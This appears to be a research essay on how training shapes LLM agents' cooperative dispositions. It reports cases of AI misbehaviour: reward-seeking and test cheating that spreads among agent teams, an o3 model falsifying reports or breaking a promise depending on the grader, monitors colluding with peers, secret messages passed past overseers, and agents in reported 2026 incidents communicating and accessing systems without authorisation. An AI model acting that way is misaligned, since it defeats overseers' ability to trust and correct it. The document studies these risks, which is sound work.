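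Some of the base models' steadiness probably doesn't come from a disposition to cooperate. With 40 rounds visible, the SmolLM2 base model cooperated more than 99% of the time in five games, whatever the payoffs. But in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each claim a sum of money and the lower claimant gets a bonus, it claimed almost the minimum, which is the least cooperative choice. A model that preferred one label or position on the list could behave like this, and a longer history wouldn't change its behaviour because it would be ignoring the history.

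The OLMo and Nemotron base models did take the game into account. They joined a mutually profitable project more than 95% of the time but almost never gave up points for others. Across these two families, the average change was about −2 points for the base models, −12 after training on example answers and −14 after preference training. The memory curse therefore seems to grow with post-training, although this evidence comes from only two families.

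Liu and colleagues also report that post-trained models cooperate less overall, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the public goods game with 40 rounds visible, average contributions fell from 58% in the base models to 37% in the final stage. The drop came entirely from three families whose base models contributed at least 98% of the time regardless of the return. In the other four families, contributions rose from 28% to 47%.

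### Giving every model the same past

When a model plays against its own copies, a small tendency to retaliate can escalate into repeated mutual retaliation. We can't tell from the final cooperation rate how much of the decline in cooperation comes from the model's reaction to past play and how much from the uncooperative history it helped create. Liu and colleagues separated the two by showing different models the same saved records of a public goods game and asking for a single decision.

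When the prompt said another round was likely, seeing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in models trained on example answers and by 22 points in models with the further training. When the prompt said this was the last round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points. The models therefore react to history even without a feud, but the results varied too much between model families to establish that the further training strengthens the reaction.

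The last-round result is also evidence about the models' motives. Keeping one's points gives a higher score in that round whatever happened earlier, so a purely selfish planner would ignore the record. The models may have been returning the treatment they saw, as a person who cares about fairness might, or just continuing the pattern in the text. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which could account for part of the effect.

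Further training can make models more cooperative in a single decision but less cooperative over many rounds, so testing only single decisions can be misleading. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one player must make a sacrifice so that everyone benefits. Models with preference or reward training volunteered about 3 percentage points more often than their predecessors in a single decision, but 7 points less often over 200 rounds. The difference shifted in the same direction in all seven model families.

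### One model through seven stages

Liu and colleagues tested seven successive versions of Nemotron-Cascade, an Nvidia model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and measured their average cooperation rates in five games.

| Latest training | Single decision | Two rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| Example answers | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| Human preferences | 56% | 58% | 39% |
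| Following instructions | 67% | 64% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 65% | 54% |
| Programming | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Repairing software | 62% | 62% | 52% |

Training on human preferences lowered cooperation by 7 points when 40 rounds were visible to the model. The next stage, which rewarded the model for following explicit instructions such as limits on format, raised cooperation by more than 14 points, though it was not meant to affect cooperation. Three stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code then left cooperation almost unchanged.

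This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to shape a model's dispositions first and build its technical skills afterwards. But nobody had deliberately trained this model to cooperate, so the result covers only incidental cooperation in one model family. A trained disposition might be more or less robust. The swings of 7 and 14 points are a reason to test cooperation again after every training stage, including those that seem irrelevant to it.

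### Does better reasoning make models selfish?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have given more cause for concern. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Agents could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish each other. The prompt described the rules but gave the agents no goal.

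| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of decisions to give 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Every ordinary model contributed more than any of the reasoning models. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people contributed 18.3 tokens. o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero, and its stated reason in one round was that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

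However, in the three o3-mini rows, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. The high setting had only one run, and its agents also punished each other more, spending so much on it that they earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Ordinary and reasoning models also differ in many other ways, so something other than reasoning may explain the gap between them.

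*The Memory Curse* makes a better comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Asking for written reasoning usually made the decline in cooperation worse. In the game where it did the most harm, when Llama 3.3 70B could see 80 rounds, it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% of the time with it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so reasoning cannot have changed any goal stored in them. The researchers suggest that written reasoning often lists past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

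Newer models don't consistently show the same effect. Affonso found that extended reasoning made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash better at strategy but hardly changed how often they cooperated. Claude Fable 5.1, a far stronger model than any in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, valued another model's credits as highly as its own in Perrault and Wilder's economy. So skill at reasoning doesn't by itself make a model selfish.

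One possible explanation is that developers train reasoning models largely on problems with a correct answer, so a model given the rules of a game but no goal may assume its task is to earn the most points. That can't fully explain the behaviour, because OpenAI's o3 withheld information in Yadav and colleagues' office game even though its instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. Researchers could learn more by giving the same model an explicit prosocial goal and varying only the amount of reasoning. If reasoning mainly helps a model act on its goals, more reasoning should raise the group's earnings.

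### What training selects for

Reinforcement learning can weaken a disposition that nobody meant to change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in average trait = covariance(trait, growth) / average growth

where growth is the factor by which training multiplies each kind of response. A trait that tends to occur in highly rewarded responses becomes more common, and one that tends to occur in poorly rewarded responses becomes rarer, even if the reward takes no account of the trait.

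Suppose a model shares useful information with a colleague in 60% of its attempts at a task. Sharing takes time, so these attempts succeed 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. If training reproduces each kind of attempt in proportion to its success, the rate of sharing falls from 60% to about 56% after one step and about 20% after ten, even though the grader penalises only failure. Real training takes smaller and less regular steps, but it also pushes the rate of sharing down.

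If sharing made attempts more likely to succeed, the same training would make sharing more common. If the model works alone, its willingness to share has no effect on its reward, which may be why training on mathematics and code did not change Nemotron's cooperation. The main danger to a cooperative disposition would then be training that puts a model with other agents but rewards it only for its own results.

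The effect of later training also depends on the tendencies the model starts with. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* notes that training cannot increase or decrease a trait that no response displays. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies the model already has. Both are reasons to instil cooperation before heavy reinforcement learning begins, for example by training on documents about well-behaved AI systems, as Tice and colleagues did.

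Customers' choices also affect which dispositions survive. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of copies of one agent, which grows or shrinks depending on whether people reward what the copies do. If people reward cooperation in 70% of periods and competition in the rest, and only copies that chose the rewarded action survive, the population's long-run growth depends on 0.7 log f + 0.3 log (1 − f), where f is the share of copies that cooperate. Growth is highest when f is 0.7. A population that always cooperated would die out the first time people rewarded competition. Real customers don't all change their minds at once, so the actual pressure is milder, but it could still favour agents that cooperate most of the time rather than always.

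### Cooperating to please the grader

Training can also replace a cooperative disposition with a tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a model that was supposed to give a random odd number noticed a stray line of data suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. A reward-seeker behaves the same as a sincere cooperator as long as the grader rewards cooperation.

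To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. One set stated that graders reward a certain style of programming and that the developer's leadership prefers another, while the other set reversed the two preferences. They then measured

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader likes it − rate when the developer likes it

A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, and one that follows the grader has a large positive gap. To check the method, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

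They then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. A late version's honesty also depended far more than an early version's on what the model believed graders reward. This held both when the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but then found it needed the tool to finish, and when it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

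Højmark and colleagues point out that a strongly reward-seeking model might keep its promises only because it infers that a grader is currently rewarding honesty, and that it might stop behaving well if the oversight changed. Because keeping promises is central to cooperation, this may be the most serious threat to a trained disposition.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that the outcome depends on the model or its training, though a single attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

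The variety of training environments may affect whether a disposition survives. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit that suits one of 100 environments is reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100. Concern for others is equally general, but it gets extra reinforcement only where helping someone raises the score. Developers could make it more likely to survive by including many environments where helping raises the score. They could check whether this works using the mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework is designed to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

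Researchers could also use Højmark and colleagues' method to test cooperation directly. They could teach one copy of a model that graders reward cooperation and developers want tough competition, and teach another copy that graders reward tough competition and developers want cooperation. If the model's cooperation is sincere, both copies should cooperate about as often. Running the test before and after each stage of training would show whether the disposition was lasting or giving way to a tendency to please graders or developers.

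### Bad habits from colleagues

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked in teams on programming problems with a defective automated test and could see their teammates' submissions. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the agents were told that they must not get round the test but could report the fault instead.

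After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. The habit also carried over to new problems. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen one.

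This resembles the memory curse because a rejected cheat stays on the record, as an old defection does. But cheating on a test breaks a rule without taking anything from a partner, so the experiments test respect for norms more than concern for others. An agent with real concern for its partners might resist a bad example better, or it might learn from its colleagues that breaking promises is normal.

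How far cheating spreads depends on the setting and the model. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. Mawer concludes that the danger lies in the rules for accepting work, not in the bad example. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times in Vaid's experiments and spotted the faulty test every time. Warnings from honest agents also slowed the spread of cheating through networks of 256 agents.

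### Dispositions that hold

Claude Opus 4.6 often kept cooperating in the last round of a game, and Fable 5.1 stayed even-handed when its choices were private. Together with Opus 5.5's record on the defective test, these results from Anthropic's models suggest that a developer can keep certain dispositions from one generation to the next. This evidence is only suggestive, because no single test covered all three models and nobody outside the company can say which part of the training was responsible.

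Deliberate training can also have lasting effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models at OpenAI for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas they were trained on, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. *Pedagogical Games* also found transfer, from public goods games to unrelated settings. However, a reward-seeker might also do well on such benchmarks if it recognised that it was being graded on good conduct. Højmark and colleagues' method could help rule this out.

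Fine-tuning is the most direct remedy for the memory curse so far. *The Memory Curse* trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation, all from a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also rose in two games the model had not trained on, from 35% to 100% in a trust game and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma. Scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge stayed about the same or improved slightly.

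It is unclear what the model learned. The researchers selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. If the model learned to weigh long-term consequences, it gained a strategic skill that an exploiter could also use, and the general benchmarks would not have detected it. If it only learned to cooperate, it may be immune to the memory curse because it no longer responds to how its partners behave. The model played only against copies of itself, so testing it against a partner that always defects would help show which it learned.

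## By what other routes could work on dispositions do harm?

Work on dispositions could do harm even if it gives an agent a lasting concern for others and adds no exploitable skill. Someone could reverse the method to make agents selfish or spiteful. Considerate agents could sell so well that they speed up AI development. Agents could also help each other against the people they serve. Finally, agents from careful developers could lose out to those from other developers.

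### Reversing the method

A method that raises the weight w an agent puts on others' payoffs can usually lower it too. Lu and colleagues' self-interested GPT-4o and Kumar and colleagues' antisocial models were made with the same methods as their better-behaved counterparts, though steering Qwen worked less well in reverse.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a spiteful agent, whose w is negative, plays exactly like a selfish one, because both always defect. They differ when an agent can give up points to hurt someone. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to destroy 4 of its partner's points, and demands 2 points for not doing so. A selfish agent would only lose a point by carrying out the threat, so a partner who knows this can refuse. An agent with w = −1/2 values the partner's loss of 4 points at 2, so the attack is worth −1 + 2 = 1 to it, and it will attack if the partner refuses. But the attack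 is still worth 1 after the partner hands over the points, so the partner has no reason to give in, and simple spite makes the agent destructive without helping it extort.

A vengeful agent, whose w turns negative only towards those who refuse it, is more dangerous. It attacks after a refusal and stops after a payment, so a partner does better to pay 2 points than to lose 4. The agent's disposition makes its threat credible, as a binding commitment would, even though the agent has no skill at making commitments. Fair agents also need some willingness to punish cheats at a loss to themselves. A developer who trains this willingness gives an extortionist much of what they need, because the extortionist then only has to change what triggers the punishment.

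Even so, malicious developers would probably gain little from research on prosocial training. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can put a minus sign in front of the partner's payoff. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write fluent text of the kind people had rated worst. With current models, a malicious user may not need training at all, since changing the prompt was enough to make GPT Sol 5.6 far less generous in Perrault and Wilder's simulated economy.

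A malicious developer may lack a way to make a bad disposition last. Methods that help concern for others survive later training might preserve spite equally well, and someone could then release a model that stayed spiteful after users fine-tuned it. The Cooperative AI Foundation advises researchers to err on the side of caution about publishing risky work, because publication is often irreversible, and to consult colleagues who care about safety. That advice applies more to methods for making dispositions durable than to methods for training altruism, which are easy to reinvent. Tests that detect spite are safer to share, although a malicious developer could also use them to check whether training a model to be spiteful had worked.

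### The precedent of human feedback

A method's commercial value creates a different sort of risk, which can arise even when everyone uses the method as intended. The best precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce answers that score well. Some of RLHF's pioneers developed it as a step towards making more advanced AI safe.

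In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human feedback to tune OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. On requests like those from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning slightly lowered scores on some other tasks, including reading comprehension and translation, but mixing ordinary text back into the training greatly reduced these losses.

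This training looks close to ideal by the standard of spillover, because it mainly changed what the model tended to do, and several measured skills declined a little. Yet people preferred the trained model's answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017, assesses whether the method sped up AI. He defends the research and guesses that his own part in it brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argues that training on good example answers works nearly as well, that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that safety researchers account for only a small share of progress. He also argues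 that holding back useful methods has a downside, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then face faster, more abrupt change.

A critic who replied to the post attributed about $10 billion of extra AI investment to ChatGPT, and most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra money would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano accepted that such an increase was plausible and guessed that it might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have caused a delay of one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would speed up AI three to five times as much as the same amount of other investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. The critic also saw a small chance of a much larger effect on competition between companies.

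Christiano and the critic also disagreed about whether RLHF had an easy substitute. The critic pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained on example conversations without RLHF and behaved too badly, in the critic's view, to be commercially viable. This would be strong evidence against Christiano if the critic is right about how Bing was trained, but the critic was guessing. The estimates of lost time are also guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work.

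Another commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety benefits of developing it early must also be small. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters. That is a reasonable defence of the benefits, but it applies equally to the harms, so a safety researcher can't count the full benefit of being early while dismissing the acceleration because someone else would soon have caused it.

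### Would cooperative agents sell?

Cooperation within a team has commercial value. In Yadav and colleagues' office game, paying OpenAI's o3 agents to share information roughly tripled the number of tasks they finished. The agents already had the skill, so a disposition to share freely might have produced a similar gain without the payments. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum to test whether cooperation would help them find security flaws in software, and OpenAI trains and sells systems in which agents delegate work to each other.

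Better teamwork would therefore probably attract investment and lead companies to give agents more to do. But companies already fund work on teamwork, so safety researchers who also work on it may add little to its benefits or its risks.

Concern for people outside the team is harder to sell. If a company's purchasing agent becomes more considerate, the company pays for it but its suppliers receive much of the benefit. The commercial incentive should therefore be weaker than it was for RLHF, which pleased the paying customers. This limits how much such research could speed up AI, but it also means companies may not do the research unless someone else funds it.

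Considerate agents could still encourage wider deployment by seeming trustworthy. A company might let an agent negotiate contracts because it behaved well in friendly tests, then find that it gives in to anyone who bluffs. Perrault and Wilder expect developers to build more durable dispositions because agents whose behaviour changes easily with context are poorly suited to long-term, independent work. Durability would make an agent's conduct easier to predict, but it would justify wider deployment only if developers had also tested that conduct against hostile partners.

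### Cooperating against the people they serve

Collusion generally means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that there is no clear technical line between collusion and cooperation. They differ in who gains and who loses, so an agent that learns only to help its partner does not learn when to refuse.

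Selfish systems can also collude. Hammond and colleagues describe how German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. Nobody had taught them to care about each other, but not undercutting each other can be profitable for sellers who compete repeatedly.

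Concern for other agents matters more when one agent has to report on another. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe use one model to check a second model's work, and they fail if the two cooperate. Suppose a monitor earns 1 point for reporting a fault, the other agent loses 3 points if the monitor reports it, and the people they serve are saved from losing 10. Write w for the monitor's weight on the other agent and v for its weight on the people. Reporting is then worth

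1 − 3w + 10v

A monitor with no concern for people (v = 0) reports only if w is below 1/3. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, cooperation is the better move whatever the partner does only if w is above 2/3. A developer who trained agents on that game alone could therefore produce a reliable cooperator that never reports its colleagues.

Concern for people solves the problem here. If w is 1, the monitor reports whenever v is above 0.2, and if it values everyone equally, it always reports. The danger comes from concern that extends only to other agents. Most of the training games described so far contain only the players, so they give an agent no practice at weighing harm to outsiders. Developers could add a bystander who loses when the players help each other, and reward the players for taking that loss into account. They could also train agents to treat honest reporting as a firm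 norm, which would help when a monitor misjudges how much harm a fault will do.

Current models show something like concern for each other. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo tested five models in seven realistic work settings in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In one setting, the model managed another agent whose work had attracted hostile comments. In another, it could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that a newcomer could work. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent concern overall, while Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up its place in the queue.

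Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than others, which is worrying if a company uses one copy of a model to check another. But the models' role also mattered. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 together supported a struggling agent 43% of the time as its manager and 14% as its peer, so these results may not predict what they would do as monitors. When asked to design experiments that might distress other models, some models refused, raised concerns or added safeguards, but the researchers saw no covert sabotage. Cassel and colleagues state that nobody has yet established a link between concern for other models and collusion in current models.

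Other evidence is more alarming but harder to interpret. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers research on this behaviour led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. She warns that oversight breaks down if an AI monitor protects its peer by not flagging failures. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute replies that models may just be "doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better.

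Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, gave pairs of agents a private channel within a larger team. Most of the models they tested tended to collude without being told to, although agents that planned collusion often did not act on it. In one published message, sent without any instruction to collude, an agent claims the job of copying posters and suggests that its partner choose another so that they don't duplicate work. Because this would count as good teamwork in most offices, researchers need to check whether the rest of the team was worse off, as well as what the agents wrote.

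### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In 2026, some OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found unauthorised ways to communicate during training. In July, during security tests, agents from the same line of research worked together to cheat and accessed systems without permission. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, was surprised by how much the agents helped each other. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) reports that they often helped peers when this didn't particularly benefit their own task, and that some risked failing their own task to learn something useful to the group.

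OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised communication to training in which agents were allowed to work together. The company believes this behaviour carried over to settings where it was forbidden. A simple team reward shows how that could happen, whether or not OpenAI used one. Suppose five agents each receive the team's total score as their reward. If one agent gives up a guaranteed point to raise each teammate's chance of scoring a point by 30 percentage points, the team loses 1 point and gains 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 on average, so the agent's own reward rises by 0.2. The reward counts teammates' points as much as the agent's own but gives no weight to anyone outside the team.

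The incidents are strong evidence that trained cooperation can spread beyond its intended setting, but weaker evidence that concern for others caused it. Perrault and Wilder point out that the agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake or may only have shared its goals, and nobody has tested whether they would keep helping a copy whose reward conflicted with their own. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may have seen the whole group as one self, in which case their sacrifices were not altruism.

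*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that it is unnatural to expect AI systems to cooperate with people but not with each other, especially when developers train them to coordinate on large projects. This is a good objection to training agents to help whoever asks, but a weaker one to training them to give people's interests full weight and to respect limits on their own authority. In the July incident, some agents refused to join in because they recognised the group's conduct was wrong, so helpfulness towards peers did not always override other norms.

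OpenAI concedes that its agents are not discerning enough about whom they collaborate with, and it is building training environments that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. This could teach them something about recognising manipulation, knowledge that an exploiter might also use. But an agent can check whether a requester has the authority to ask by following a fixed procedure, which takes much less insight than working out what the other agent wants.

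### When only some developers take part

Even if concern for others never led to collusion, it might put developers who train their agents to have it at a disadvantage. Hammond and colleagues warn that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to prevent conflict if private, self-interested developers build their agents independently. Careful developers might make agents that yield, while others make agents that exploit those agents. Even Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' reciprocating agent took advantage of unconditional altruists.

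The size of the disadvantage depends on what the careful developers train. Suppose a fraction p of all agents always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the rest always defect. Over a single round with a random partner, cooperators average 3p points and defectors average 1 + 4p, so defectors do better by 1 + p. Developers who refuse to train unconditional cooperation therefore gain more as others adopt it, from 1.1 points when 10% of agents cooperate to 1.9 when 90% do.

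If the careful developers use tit-for-tat instead and each pair plays ten rounds, their agents average 9 + 21p points and the defectors average 10 + 4p. Tit-for-tat does better once p is above 1/17, or about 6%. A small group of careful developers could therefore do well without waiting for the rest, if their agents meet the same partners repeatedly and can see what those partners did.

The risk is greater in bargaining. In the game of Chicken described earlier, each driver scores 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. When a fraction p of drivers always swerve and the rest never do, those who swerve average 0.5 + 0.5p and those who don't average 1.5p. Never swerving therefore scores higher once more than half of the other drivers swerve, so if careful developers made most agents yield, other developers would be tempted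 to build stubborn ones.

The yielding agents still benefit society by preventing a great deal of damage. The two drivers' combined score is 2 whenever at least one of them swerves. If half of all drivers yield, a quarter of meetings end in a crash, compared with all of them if nobody yields. But the yielding agents' owners get less than an equal share of the benefit, which could shift customers and money towards the least careful developers over time.

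One response is to start with dispositions that also benefit the agent's owner. Hammond and colleagues suggest reducing vengefulness and the habit of seeing every interaction as zero-sum. A negotiator with that habit misses deals that would have helped its own side, so even a selfish developer has a reason to remove it. An agent's generosity towards strangers gives its owner no such advantage and would probably need outside support, such as marketplaces that admit only agents that pass a test of fair dealing.

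### The same risks from cooperative skills

Cooperative skills are riskier than cooperative dispositions in one respect, because a selfish agent can use them without reversing them. Negotiation skill is also more commercially attractive than concern for others, since whoever buys the agent keeps what it wins, so research that improved this skill would probably attract more investment.

For collusion, the risks from disposition and from skill are closer in size. Concern for other agents can give a monitor a motive to protect them, while skill helps agents hide what they are doing. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models tried to pass secret messages while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%, although none had been trained for the task. Those models are now old, but the rise suggests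 that more capable agents will be harder to monitor. Skill at modelling others can also help an honest monitor notice collusion, so whether it increases the risk depends partly on the monitor's disposition.

Competition between companies tends to spread dangerous skills faster than generous dispositions. If one company gives its agents better negotiating skills, companies without them lose and have a strong reason to catch up. Hammond and colleagues describe how agents that exploit each other's weaknesses can drive each other to develop ever more sophisticated strategies, possibly without limit. But if one company makes its agents more generous, it bears much of the loss itself, and its rivals have little reason to follow.
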